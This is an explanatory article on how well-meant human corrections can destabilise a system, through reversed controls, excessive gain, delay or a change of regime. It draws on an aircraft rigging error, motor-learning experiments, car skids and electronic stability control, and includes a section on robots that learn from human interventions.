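# When intuitive human corrections push a system toward danger

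## How a sensible correction can make things worse

People keep machines on course by noticing when something is off and correcting it. Drivers turn the steering wheel, plant operators adjust valves and pumps, and people who train robots and AI models take over a task or mark an answer as bad. This usually works, even with machines they understand poorly. But on 11 November 2018, it endangered the crew of an Air Astana Embraer 190. Maintenance technicians in Portugal had just installed the cables to the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft left or right, the wrong way round. Flight data described by FlightGlobal show the aircraft rolled more than 90° to the left while the control yoke was turned hard to the right, which would have been the correct response on a correctly rigged Embraer 190. The crew landed after two unstable approaches.

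### The feedback loop in numbers

A correction is any action, order or rating by which a person tries to change what a system is doing. It is part of a feedback loop. The person sees an error, meaning a gap between what the system does and what it should do, and acts to reduce it. The system responds, and the person looks again and acts on any error that remains. The person doesn't need an exact theory of the system, because each new correction can make up for mistakes in the last one.

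Call the error x and the correction u. At each step

x(next) = x + b·u

where b stands for the way the system responds. The sign of b is the direction of effect: whether pushing the control one way moves the outcome up or down. The size of b is the strength of the response. The person pushes against the error they see, so u = −k·x, where k is the gain, meaning how large a correction they make for an error of a given size. Putting the two together gives

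x(next) = (1 − b·k)·x

and everything depends on that multiplier. With b = 1 and k = 0.5 it is one half, and an error of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5. Now let b be −1 and change nothing else. The person makes the same correction for the same reason, the multiplier is 1.5, and 10 becomes 15, then 22.5. Each result seems to call for a bigger push, and the bigger push does more damage. Put b back to 1 and let the person push harder, with k = 2.5. The multiplier is now −1.5, so 10 becomes −15, then 22.5. This person pushes the right way every time, and too far. In general the error dies out only if b·k lies between 0 and 2.

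After two steps, both mistakes produce an error of 22.5, but they need different remedies. Someone who has the direction wrong must reverse. Pushing more gently, say with k = 0.1, only slows the growth, taking an error of 10 to 11 and then 12.1. Someone who pushes too hard must ease off, because reversing would turn an error of 10 into 35 in a single step. An observer can distinguish the two mistakes by watching which side the error is on, but not by its size. The error grows on one side if the direction is wrong and flips from side to side if the gain is too high.

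So far the person has seen the error as it stands. Delay, the time between a correction and its visible effect, changes the sums a good deal. Suppose the person reacts to the error of one step earlier, with b = 1:

x(next) = x − k·x(previous)

Without delay, k = 1 is the ideal gain and removes the error at once. With one step of delay, the same gain keeps the error from ever settling. If the error jumps from 0 to 10, it stays at 10 for one step because the person is still responding to the earlier 0. It then falls to 0, but the person is now responding to the 10 from one step earlier and pushes the error to −10. Six steps after the jump, the error is back at 10 and the cycle repeats.

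This follows from solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number r, which must satisfy r² − r + k = 0. When k exceeds one quarter, the two roots are complex numbers, so the error swings back and forth. Each root has size √k, so the swings shrink if k is below 1, stay the same size if k is 1 and grow if k is above 1. At k = 1 the roots correspond to a turn of 60° per step, which is why the swings repeat every six steps.

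| Situation | b | k | Delay in steps | Error at steps 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Wrong direction | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8, 50.6, 75.9, 113.9 |
| Too large | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.8, 50.6, −75.9, 113.9 |
| Late, gentle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3 |
| Late, at the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
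| Late and too large | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.3 |

The swings to watch for are those that grow, because swinging is not in itself a bad sign. *On oscillation of difference equations with continuous time and variable delays* (2019) gives the example of a gain of 0.27 with one step of delay, just past the threshold of 0.25 where swinging begins. Starting from an error of 10, that loop overshoots by less than 0.01, which nobody would notice.

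The longer a person has to wait to see the results of a correction, the gentler the correction must be. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, states the exact limits on the gain, which he credits to Levin and colleagues and to Kuruklis. With a delay of d steps, the error dies out only if the gain is above 0 and below 2·cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). That upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the upper limit.

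### Four kinds of failure

People controlling a system can't see b, so they act on an internal model, their often unspoken beliefs about how the system responds to what they do. Suppose a person wants to remove half the error at each step and believes the response has strength B. They apply u = −0.5·x/B, and the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.5·b/B. The error dies out as long as b/B lies between 0 and 4, so the correction eventually works even if the system responds almost four times as strongly as the person thinks, or much more weakly. But if they have the sign of the response wrong, the error grows, however small the correction. Delay also reduces the tolerance for underestimating the response. A delay of one step cuts the permissible factor from four to two, and a delay of two steps cuts it to about 1.2.

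People mostly form their internal models within one operating regime, a range of conditions in which a system responds to its controls in the same way. In the arithmetic, this means b and the delay stay constant. Outside that range, the same habits can fail in four ways.

The direction of a correction can be wrong, as it was over Portugal and can be for a driver whose car has begun to skid. Abdelghani and Tweed (2010), in *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, point out that a person with the wrong sign also learns the wrong way, strengthening the commands that they should weaken. Even experts can miss a reversal for days. According to Aerossurance's *ERJ-190 Flying Control Rigging Error*, an aviation consultancy's digest of the official investigation, technicians spent 11 days on a flight-control warning message without finding the swapped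 cables, and the crew's routine check before take-off missed them too. The manufacturer afterwards developed a maintenance display that compares the command at the yoke with the actual position of the ailerons, so technicians can measure the sign of b directly and safely on the ground.

A correction in the right direction can still make things worse if it is too late or too large. How large a correction can safely be depends on the delay, and vice versa. With a gain of 1.5, meaning each correction is 1.5 times the observed error, a system settles quickly if there is no delay but diverges if there is a delay of one step. Pilots can get into a growing oscillation this way even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. A designer can therefore fix the problem either by lowering the gain or by showing the person the result sooner.

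A person can also make things worse because they have not adjusted to a change in how the system responds. Suppose b rises from 1 to 5 while k stays at 0.5, a gain that had worked all day. The error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, the same numbers the heavy-handed person produced above. Mathematically, this failure appears as a wrong direction or an excessive gain, but it deserves separate treatment because the remedy differs. Telling this person to be gentler in general would spoil their control in the old regime. They need to know that the regime has changed, and they need time to adapt, which a driver who suddenly resumes control from automation may not have.

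The last kind of failure comes from what the person observes and when, and it can happen even when the direction and gain of the correction are right. If a gauge reads 4 units too high, a person who stops when the reading reaches zero leaves a true error of −4. If the gauge sticks at 10, a person with k = 0.5 subtracts 5 units at every step for as long as they trust it, even after the true error has passed zero.

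Judging too soon does similar harm in systems with an inverse response, where the output first moves away from its final value and then toward it. Suppose a push of −5 first raises the error by 2 and a step later lowers it by 7. An error of 10 rises to 12, then falls to 5 if the person waits. If the person instead takes the 12 as proof that the direction was wrong and applies the opposite push, the error falls to 3 at the next step, which looks like success. One step later, the delayed effect of the second push brings the error back to 10. Reversing when the error grows was right for the swapped cables, but here it cancels a push that was working.

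### When the system learns from the correction

Mistakes of all four kinds can do great harm, but they usually end with the incident. The mechanics refit the cables, or the person works out what is going on. When the system learns from a correction, the effects can outlast the incident. An AI system that learns from a correction changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Much of the research concerns interventions, corrections in which the person temporarily takes control. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that copy what the person did, treat it as evidence about reward, or count the takeover itself against whatever the robot had been doing.

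In the running example, suppose b is −1 and the machine runs itself with u = +0.5·x, which is correct in this regime and halves the error at each step. A supervisor who believes b is 1 thinks the control is moving in the wrong direction. The supervisor takes over when the error is 10 and applies u = −0.5·x, which raises the error to 15.

A system that copies the action (imitation learning) learns the rule u = −0.5·x. The next time it enters this regime, the error will grow by 50% at every step, with no person at the controls to stop it.

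A system that infers the wish behind an action (reward inference) assumes that people more or less act to get what they want. If it knows that b is −1, it will conclude that this person prefers an error of 15 to one of 10. This is arguably worse than copying the action, because the system will apply its belief about what people want in every regime, including those where the supervisor would have done fine. The inference would be correct if the system also knew what the supervisor believed about b. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites a related worry from earlier work that a correction may fall outside the explanations a robot can consider, and may mislead the robot if it takes the correction at face value.

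Even if a system doesn't copy the bad push, treating the takeover as a sign of failure makes it rate u = +0.5·x lower, so it unlearns the only thing that was working.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes how some methods also learn from the moments when the person does *not* step in. The gauge that reads 4 too high then causes a different problem, because when the supervisor is satisfied with the reading and does nothing, these methods count that as approval of an error of −4.

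There is still little evidence on how often real corrections are poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while, not in response to a single bad action. Their corrective actions also scored worse than their demonstrations of the same tasks. The researchers scored actions against a policy they had trained themselves, and a clumsy correction is much milder than a reversed one. Still, the result is evidence against any method that treats corrections as expert performance. The late takeovers also matter because they add a delay to the control loop before the correction begins.

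*OopsieRecover* (2026) shows how a correction can keep influencing a system after the incident that prompted it. Its method is for robots whose models turn camera images and written instructions into movement. It stores every intervention in a growing dataset, where the steps just before the takeover count as evidence of failing behaviour and the person's actions count as the preferred way to continue. The person also describes each correction and assigns it a type, and the method derives one common objective from all corrections of that type. This is a sensible way to draw a general lesson from scattered incidents, but it will generalise a mistaken lesson just as easily. The description offers little protection, because it comes from the same person with the same internal model.

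More data may not help either. If people's corrections are sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak, the errors tend to cancel as the dataset grows. But if people are wrong about which direction to correct in, they make the same error every time, and more data only reinforces it. Even a correction that works in one situation can be dangerous in another. If a pilot had learned to fly the miswired Embraer by turning the yoke the wrong way, an autopilot trained to copy that pilot would have been dangerous in every properly rigged aircraft in the fleet.

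## Why people push the wrong way, and how long they take to relearn

People can get used to controls that work backwards, but in laboratory experiments it takes them hundreds or thousands of attempts, and their first reaction is often still the old one long after they have understood the problem. What a person must already know to learn from a mistake helps explain why this is so hard.

### What an error can teach

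People can learn from missing a target that something should change, but not which way to change it. To know that, they need to know how each command affects the error, which Abdelghani and Tweed call the sensitivity derivative. This is b in the last section's arithmetic. A real arm has many muscles, and an error has a direction as well as a size, so the full sensitivity derivative is a table with one number for each pairing of a muscle command with a component of the error.

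The last section followed a single error through a series of corrections. Learning is different, because it changes the command a person will use next time. Suppose someone repeats a task with a command u that starts at 0, and each attempt ends with an error e = 10 + b·u. The person believes that the response has strength B, and after each attempt makes a fifth of the change that would remove the error if B were right:

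u(next) = u − 0.2·e/B

The error on the next attempt is then

e(next) = (1 − 0.2·b/B)·e

If b and B are both 1, ten attempts reduce the error from 10 to about 1.1. Someone who thinks the control is twice as powerful as it is (B = 2) changes the command too little each time and still has an error of 3.5 after ten attempts, but the error keeps shrinking. As with a single correction, when the person has the direction right, only an extreme underestimate of the control's power makes the error grow. But if b is −1 and B is 1, the multiplier is 1.2, and practice makes the person worse, with the error rising from 10 to 62 after ten attempts. Paying closer attention to the errors doesn't help, because the person responds to them by changing the command in the wrong direction.

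People recover by revising B. In this noiseless example, two attempts are enough. The command went from 0 to −2 and the error rose from 10 to 12, so b must be −1. Real movements are noisy, and the true derivative varies with the arm's position and speed, so people need far more evidence. Abdelghani and Tweed defend implicit supervision, the theory that the brain estimates these derivatives from feedback. It would explain why people find it harder to adapt to goggles that reverse their view than to goggles that shift or magnify it. Shifting and magnifying don't change the signs of the derivatives, so learning based on the old estimates still goes in the right direction.

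### Thousands of reversed movements

To test the theory, Abdelghani and Tweed had five people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. The joystick worked normally for the first 1,000 movements. On three or four later days, people made 1,000 movements a day with both axes reversed, so that pushing forward moved the cursor down and pushing right moved it left. During every movement the target jumped sideways, usually by 60% of the remaining distance. People had two seconds to set off in the right direction and then change course correctly.

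At first, the five people using the reversed joystick made mistakes both in setting off and in changing course. They tended to set off the wrong way and then try to correct, and one person's path included a tight U-turn into another wrong direction. Over the last 1,000 reversed movements, all five set off and changed course about as accurately and promptly as they had with the normal joystick. All of them had clearly improved, but with only five people, a statistical test could easily miss a remaining difference.

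Three of the five knew that the experiment involved a reversal. The other two learned it but could never state it, even when the researchers questioned them afterwards. None of the five felt that working out the relation or deliberately reversing their hand helped. Chasing the target without thinking about the hand worked. In a second experiment, the cursor was mirrored and also rotated by 30°. Five people, four of whom had taken part in the first experiment, learned this more slowly, and none could describe it afterwards.

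So what people say about a control is a poor guide to whether they have mastered it. This is a problem for learning methods that rely on people to explain their corrections, since someone may make good corrections but explain them badly.

### Automatic and deliberate learning

Studies of mirror-reversed reaching give deliberate thought a much larger role. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, had 12 people reach for targets under a left-right reversal for an hour a day over five days, more than 3,800 reaches each. Before each reach, people tapped the place they meant to aim for. The researchers counted any gap between that aim and the hand's actual direction as automatic, unconscious learning.

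The targets lay 22.5° to either side of the mirror line, so the correct reach was 45° away from the target, at its mirror image. On the first day people aimed 40.5° away on average, but their hands drifted another 8.0° unintentionally, so they overshot. This automatic drift seems to respond to the gap between where people aim and where the cursor goes. If someone aims left and sees the cursor go right, their hand will drift further left. That would close the gap with a normal cursor, but under a mirror it sends the cursor further right. By the fifth day the drift had shrunk to 2.2°, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and people were solving the task by aiming 43.6° away.

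Another 12 people practised with a cursor rotated by 45°. Their automatic learning helped throughout, contributing 16.7° on the first day and 13.9° on the last. The difference fits the theory of sensitivity derivatives. Moving the hand 1° clockwise still moves the cursor 1° clockwise under a rotation, but moves it 1° counterclockwise under a mirror.

Wilterson and Taylor estimate that automatic learning would begin to help with the mirror after 10 to 14 days. They based this on a straight line through the average, but individuals varied widely. By the end of training, they ranged from about 15° in the harmful direction to about 15° in the helpful one.

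Having to report an aim before every reach may also have encouraged people to rely on strategy. Wang and Taylor, in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, removed any reason to use a strategy by telling 13 people that they could not control the cursor's direction and should ignore it and reach straight for the target. Whatever the hand did, the cursor travelled to the target's mirror image. People's hands still drifted in the direction that would have made the error worse under a real mirror, by 15.8° at the end of the first day and 10.8° at the end of the third. This shows clearly which way automatic learning goes by default, but not whether people would eventually have reversed it, because their movements had no effect on the cursor's direction and so gave them no evidence about which way to correct.

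*Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* (Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith, 2021) likewise found, in three experiments with 47 people, that automatic adaptation amplifies errors when people see their movements mirrored. The prevailing theory is that the brain learns to predict the results of its commands and plans movements from the updated predictions. The results better fit a simpler process, in which errors adjust the commands directly. This process requires an assumption about which way to adjust them, and a mirror makes the usual assumption false.

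A more recent experiment found no automatic learning, harmful or helpful, under a mirror. Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026), in *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, gave 42 people a small 20° distortion without telling them. All 22 people who had a rotation learned to correct for it, but only 11 of the 20 who had a mirror did so within the 240 practice reaches. When the researchers hid the cursor and asked people to reach straight for the target, the rotation groups were still off by about 15° in the direction they had learned. In the mirror groups, the average change was 1.4° for those who had learned and −0.3° for those who hadn't.

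The size of the distortion may explain the disagreement. The targets were only 10° from the mirror line, and people's reaches under the mirror varied enough to cross that line often. Each crossing flips the direction of the error, so successive errors may have pushed the automatic process in opposite directions. The statistical evidence for no effect was also weak. In any case, none of these four studies found that automatic learning helped the average person with a mirror.

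### Fast movements revert

The joystick experiment, in which people learned to reverse without thinking about their hands, is harder to reconcile with all this, but Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, offer a way. They had ten people use a mirror-reversed cursor to follow a target that moved continuously and unpredictably, leaving little time to choose a new aim. By the end of one session, people were following it smoothly. They lagged an average of 191 ms further behind than they had without the mirror, whereas earlier work suggests that working out a new aim for each movement would have added about 300 ms. Yang and colleagues conclude that people had built a new way of controlling the cursor, separate from the old one.

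People learned to reverse their responses to the slow parts of the target's motion, but they responded to the fastest parts much as they had before the mirror was introduced. Someone who has learned a reversed control at a comfortable pace may therefore still push the wrong way in an emergency.

People have time to aim when reaching for a fixed target but not when tracking a moving one, so they may have solved the two tasks differently. Deliberate aiming can also become quicker with practice. Wilterson and Taylor's subjects took 1.4 seconds to choose and report an aim at first and 0.7 seconds by the fifth day, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the strategy was becoming a habit.

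Researchers are still revising the distinction between automatic and deliberate corrections. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* that people can also change their aim without realising it, depending on what they blame for an error. They gradually rotated the cursor by up to 70° and later asked people to reach straight for the target. People who had been warned of the rotation carried over less of the learned correction than people who had been told to expect a bias in their own movements. This suggests that a warning helps people drop a correction once they no longer need it. The experiment used rotations, so it doesn't show that a warning would fix a reversed response.

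### When the deliberate belief is wrong

Deliberate corrections depend on people's beliefs about motion, which can be systematically wrong. Caramazza and colleagues reported in 1981 that people underestimate the role of inertia in the motion of projectiles. If an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second drops a parcel from a height of 80 metres, the parcel falls for about four seconds and, ignoring air resistance, lands about 200 metres beyond the point of release. A person who expects it to fall straight down will release it about 200 metres too late.

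This mistake is easier to unlearn than a reversal, because releasing the parcel earlier does move the landing point back, as the person would expect. A few practice drops would probably fix it, even if the person never learned the physics, so the danger is greatest when there is only one attempt.

The form of the feedback also affects whether people find the right strategy. In *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation*, Chen, Abram and colleagues (2025) gave people 150 attempts at a mirror-reversed reaching task online. Some saw where the cursor ended up, and others saw a number giving the size and direction of the same error. Of the 50 people who saw the cursor, 42 learned the reversal, compared with 33 of the 71 who saw the number. Both groups received the feedback after an 800 ms delay, which largely rules out automatic learning. An operator who has to discover that a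 control has reversed will probably do better with a picture of the result than with a number on a gauge.

### Preparing people for a reversal

Telling operators about a reversal is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop them from first moving the wrong way. Abdelghani and Tweed discuss an experiment by Day and Lyon, who told people to move in the opposite direction whenever a target jumped. After several hundred attempts, people still moved toward the jump before reversing. The display was normal, so the result is more about how well an instruction works than about how people learn a new control, but an instruction is often all that operators get.

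Practice can remove the wrong movement, but it takes more repetitions than most training programmes could provide. The joystick subjects each made at least 3,000 reversed movements, far more than a driver on a skid course will get to make. Where a designer can keep the direction of effect constant, by changing the controls or letting software translate the command, that is likely to be a better use of effort than training. A change only in the size of the effect, such as a different steering ratio when a driver resumes control, should be easier to learn than a reversal.

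If training is the only option, it has to include the situations in which people will need the skill. Gritsenko and Kalaska trained people to reach for stationary targets under a mirror and then made the targets jump. Many people who had learned to set off correctly still made their first course change in the wrong direction. Abdelghani and Tweed's subjects, who had practised with jumping targets, learned both to set off and to change course correctly. Abdelghani and Tweed suggest that people learn the sensitivity derivative only for the conditions they have practised in, which a sudden jump takes them outside. A final test at walking pace with no surprises could therefore pass someone who will push the wrong way when something unexpected happens.

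The same applies to a system that learns from these people. If an operator briefly pushes the wrong way and then reverses, the correction contains both the wrong response and the right one. A system that copies only the start of each correction would learn the operator's old habit, even if the operator went on to push the right way.

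## Checking the direction of effect in cars: skids and overcorrection

On a road with good grip, a car responds to the steering wheel in the same way for years, so drivers stop thinking about it. When the tyres start to slide, the response changes within a fraction of a second. If the front wheels are sliding, turning the steering wheel further makes the car turn less, which fits how people often describe a skid, as steering that works backwards. If the rear wheels are sliding, the steering still works in its usual direction, and drivers get into trouble mainly by braking, steering too much or straightening the wheel too late.

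### How a tyre grips

A tyre can push a car sideways only if it points slightly away from the direction it is travelling. *Study of Car Loss of Control on a Dynamic Simulator* (Sauvage, Chanton and Perron, 2001) defines a wheel's slip angle as the angle between where the wheel points and where it travels. As the tyre rolls, the rubber touching the road sticks to it and stretches sideways, which pulls the car toward where the tyre points.

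At small slip angles, doubling the angle roughly doubles the sideways force. At larger angles, part of the rubber begins to slide and the force grows more slowly. It reaches a peak, on dry asphalt typically somewhere between 5° and 10°, and then falls. A simple formula with about the right shape is

F = 2·P·s / (1 + s²)

where P is the peak force and s is the slip angle divided by the angle at which the peak occurs. Suppose the peak is at 8°. Increasing the slip angle from 4° to 6° raises the force from 80% to 96% of the peak, but increasing it from 10° to 12° lowers the force from 98% to 92%. Real tyres usually lose force more gradually than this.

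If b is the change in sideways force for a small extra turn of the steering wheel, b is positive before the force peaks, zero at the peak and negative beyond it. Beyond the peak, extra steering makes the car turn less, but it doesn't send the car the other way because the force keeps its direction. A driver who wants to turn more must turn the wheel back a little.

Braking force has a peak too, and braking uses the same grip as steering. If a tyre can supply a total force P in any direction, a braking force B leaves at most √(P² − B²) for turning. Using 80% of the grip for braking leaves up to 60% for turning, but using 95% leaves only 31%. If the wheel locks, friction opposes its slide no matter which way the wheel points, so steering has almost no effect. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing brake pressure whenever a wheel is about to lock.

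### When the front wheels slide

In a front-wheel skid, or understeer, the car runs wide of the path the driver is steering. Sauvage and colleagues studied this kind of skid with 124 drivers in a moving simulator built around a Renault Clio. They told the drivers the study was about ergonomics. After 30 km of ordinary road, the drivers met several hazards, including a wet right-hand bend with a radius of 150 metres and enough grip for a sideways acceleration of 0.35 g.

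A car going round a bend needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, where v is its speed and R is the bend's radius. The highest speed at which a car could hold this bend works out at about 82 km/h. When drivers first felt something abnormal, the most common speed was 80 km/h among those who stayed in their lane and 100 km/h among those who didn't, though the two groups overlapped a good deal. At 100 km/h the bend requires 0.52 g, which no amount of steering could have supplied.

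All the drivers turned the wheel further into the bend, although more steering could not work in this situation. By the time they felt they had lost control, some had turned it by as much as 320°. About a fifth of those who left their lane steered much further and faster than everyone else, and 21 of the 61 braked. Drivers who felt in the most danger tended to brake more and steer faster. The experiment doesn't show how often this made the skid worse, because drivers who are running out of road have more reason to steer hard.

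To recover, the driver should come off the accelerator, ease the brake if they are pressing it hard, and turn the steering wheel back slightly until the front tyres grip, then steer into the bend again as the car slows. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Skid Control and Recovery*, part of the US state's manual for commercial drivers, likewise tells drivers to stop turning or braking so hard and let the vehicle slow down. This is the part of skid control that really is counterintuitive, because the driver has to steer less just as the car is leaving the road. The driver also needs space, since slowing from 100 to 82 km/h at 2 metres per second squared takes about 2.5 seconds and 64 metres.

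Drivers may not know which end of the car is sliding. In the Renault experiment, the front tyres had the larger slip angles, but only 10 of 60 drivers who lost control reported that the front had slipped to the left when they first noticed something wrong. Some of the others may have described the same slip as the car going straight on.

### When the rear wheels slide

In a rear-wheel skid, or oversteer, the tail swings toward the outside of the bend and the nose points too far in. Hard braking can cause it by locking the rear wheels, and so can too much power in a rear-wheel-drive car. In a right-hand bend, the tail slides left and the car points too far right, so the driver needs to steer left. The traditional advice to "steer into the skid" means steering left, the way the tail is sliding, but a driver can easily take it to mean steering further into the bend. Telling drivers to look where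 they want to go and steer there is clearer.

Many people do this without being taught. Katzourakis, Velenis and Happee, in *Driver Control Actions in High-Speed Circular Driving*, had six people drive a rally-prepared Ford Escort around a small circle on dirt, fast enough to keep it sliding. Drivers steered against changes in the car's yaw rate (the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis) after about 0.4 seconds, and responded to changes in the angle of the slide after about 0.2 seconds. The three with no racing experience were about as quick as the three racing drivers. However, all six knew that the car would slide, and the analysis counted only steering movements that looked like responses. Two of the six still lost control completely on their first run, including a racing driver who didn't know the car.

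Steering the right way at first is only part of the recovery. The driver must also stop braking so that the rear wheels can roll and regain their sideways grip. They should keep their eyes on the road ahead, since people tend to steer toward what they are looking at, such as an oncoming car. They must also start straightening the steering wheel while the car is still coming back into line. Georgia's manual warns that a vehicle returning to its course tends to keep turning, and may skid in the opposite direction unless the driver quickly turns the wheel the other way.

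This second skid can be worse than the first. If the nose is swinging back at 40° per second and the driver straightens the wheel 0.35 seconds late, the car has turned 14° too far. The driver then has to correct a slide in the opposite direction, with the same delay. In driving simulators and track tests, Mastinu, Previati and colleagues (2024), in *How Drivers Lose Control of the Car*, found that drivers' steering can make a car unstable after a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a severe lane change, mainly because of the delay in their steering.

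Mastinu and colleagues also found unstable limit cycles, which are swings of a critical size above which swings grow and below which they die out. The simple loop at the start of the report had no such threshold, because it corrected errors of every size in the same proportion. A tyre's force stops growing at its peak, so a large slide leaves the driver with proportionally less force to correct it. Someone who has always caught small slides may therefore spin after a large one without having changed their technique, and they can learn little from their past success about where the threshold lies.

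### When a wheel drops off the pavement

Drivers can also lose control by steering back onto the road after a wheel has dropped off its edge. Suppose the right-hand wheels drop onto a soft shoulder a few centimetres below the asphalt. The driver steers left, but the side of the front tyre rubs against the edge and the car doesn't climb back. The driver turns the steering wheel further until the tyre suddenly climbs onto the asphalt, where it has much more grip and is turned at a large angle.

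The driver steers in the correct direction throughout, but the car's response to the steering becomes stronger just when the correction is largest. The change can be considerable even without a raised edge. In another of the Renault simulator's hazards, a return from the verge to the road, the available grip rose from 0.6 g to 1 g. At a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in about 1.2 seconds. The driver then steers hard to the right to stay out of the oncoming lane, which can start a rear-wheel skid.

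A driver who drops a wheel off the road should at first hold the steering steady, stay partly on the shoulder and slow down gently. Once the car is slow, the driver can steer back with a small turn, preferably where the edge is low, and should straighten the steering as soon as the front tyre is back on the road.

*People Table 34. Drivers of Passenger Vehicles in Fatal Crashes*, published by FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, lists overcorrection for 1,280 of the 15,954 drivers (8.0%) in fatal single-vehicle crashes in 2020, and for 254 of the 25,160 drivers (1.0%) in fatal crashes with several vehicles. Overcorrection often accompanies another mistake, and the table can list more than one factor per driver. It lists speeding for 29.5% of the drivers in single-vehicle crashes. The figures don't separate overcorrection at pavement edges from overcorrection after skids, sudden swerves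 or other causes, and they depend on what investigators could reconstruct afterwards. Drivers who have just resumed control from automation can also overcorrect.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the driver's steering as evidence of where they want to go, and then helps the car go there. Sensors measure the steering angle, the speed and the actual yaw rate. From the first two, the software calculates the yaw rate the driver is asking for. A common simplified formula is

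requested yaw rate = v·δ / (L·(1 + K·v²))

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels, L the distance between the axles and K a constant describing how the particular car responds at higher speeds. At 20 metres per second, with front wheels turned 2°, axles 2.7 metres apart and K = 0.002, the request is about 8° per second.

If the car is actually turning at 20° per second, the tail must be sliding, so ESC brakes mainly the front wheel on the outside of the bend, which pulls the nose back out. If the car is turning at only 3° per second, the front is sliding, and ESC typically brakes the rear wheel on the inside to pull the nose in. Drivers can't brake individual wheels themselves, because they have one pedal for all four. In both cases ESC may also reduce engine power. It can't create grip, though, so a car that enters a bend far too fast will still leave the road.

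*Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance* (Markkula, Benderius and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of crash statistics which found that ESC prevents about 40% of control-loss crashes in passenger cars. In US government crash data from 2013 to 2015, a vehicle with ESC was about 52% less likely than a similar vehicle without it to be in a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover. The United States has required ESC on most new light vehicles since September 2011.

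Simulator studies give similar results. In *An empirical study of the effectiveness of electronic stability control system* (Papelis, Watson and Brown, 2009), which tested 120 drivers, 5% lost control with ESC and 30% without. A coalition formed by the two largest ESC suppliers financed an early simulator study that Papelis helped to lead, according to WardsAuto's *New Study Confirms ESC Effectiveness*. The crash statistics are therefore a useful check, and they show the same direction of effect.

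ESC can't help a driver who doesn't steer. Markkula and colleagues put 48 truck drivers in a simulator where a car cut in front of them and braked for no apparent reason. As it did so, the road's grip fell from 0.7 to 0.25, with no visible change in the surface. Braking alone could not prevent a collision, but 11 drivers never steered around the car, and all of them hit it. In total, 25 drivers collided. Only nine steered sharply enough to need ESC. Three lost control, one without ESC and two with it, which is far too few to judge the system.

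The researchers then told 24 of the drivers that cars would sometimes brake in front of them and that they might have to steer. In these repeated trials, the drivers steered in 285 of 287 cases, and ESC clearly reduced loss of control. The two results are compatible because drivers who expected the hazard got into situations that ESC can correct, while many of those who were surprised never got into them.

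ESC also changes what drivers should do. DrivingTests.co.nz, a New Zealand driver-education site, tells drivers of older cars to come off the accelerator and steer into a rear-wheel skid. With ESC, it advises them to keep the brake fully pressed if they need to stop and to steer where they want to go. It warns that a driver who steers into the skid just as ESC takes effect could steer off the road, because the system tries to bring the car into line with the front wheels. In a rear-wheel skid, drivers of both kinds of car first turn the steering wheel in the same direction. The main differences with ESC are that the driver no longer has to release the brake and that a large or prolonged turn of the steering wheel becomes riskier.

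ESC is useful because it treats the steering angle as the direction the driver wants, but this also creates a risk. A driver who leaves the wheel turned left after the car has come back into line may just be late in straightening it, yet ESC still treats the angle as intended. Markkula and colleagues looked for conflicts of this kind between drivers and the system. In the surprise scenario, experienced drivers reversed the steering wheel more often with ESC than without it, while novices did so less often. The pattern didn't reappear in the repeated trials, so it may have been due to chance. ESC also has limited control over the car, since it can brake wheels but the driver still chooses the direction.

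### Does skid training help?

The evidence for short skid courses is poor, even though it seems obvious that drivers should practise skids somewhere safe. From 1979 to 1994, Norway required new drivers to take one course on driving in the dark and another on slippery roads. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that the course on darkness reduced crash risk for a couple of years while the one on slippery roads increased it. Both effects appeared only among men. Christensen and Glad (1996) compared drivers of heavy vehicles with and without a slippery-road course. All three of their methods suggested that the trained drivers had a higher risk, though only one result was statistically significant.

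A 1995 Oregon study by Jones found no change in crash rates among young women who had practised in a skid car, and apparently higher rates among young men in the two years after training. *Effects of Defensive Vehicle Handling Training on Novice Driver Safety* (Stanley and Mueller, 2010), which summarises that study, adds that the trained drivers had relatively fewer crashes on slick surfaces. This counts against the view that the course taught them nothing, or that it simply made them reckless on slippery roads.

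Stanley and Mueller also ran a randomised trial in Montana, which avoids the problem that careful drivers may be more likely to volunteer. They assigned 347 teenagers either to a day of classroom and skid-car training or to no extra training, and followed them for four years. The trained group's skid-recovery scores improved during the day. But after adjusting for how much people drove, the two groups did not differ significantly in crashes or near misses. A trial of this size could miss a worthwhile benefit. About 18% of each group had reported a crash before the training, and the trial would probably not have detected a drop from a rate like that to 12%.

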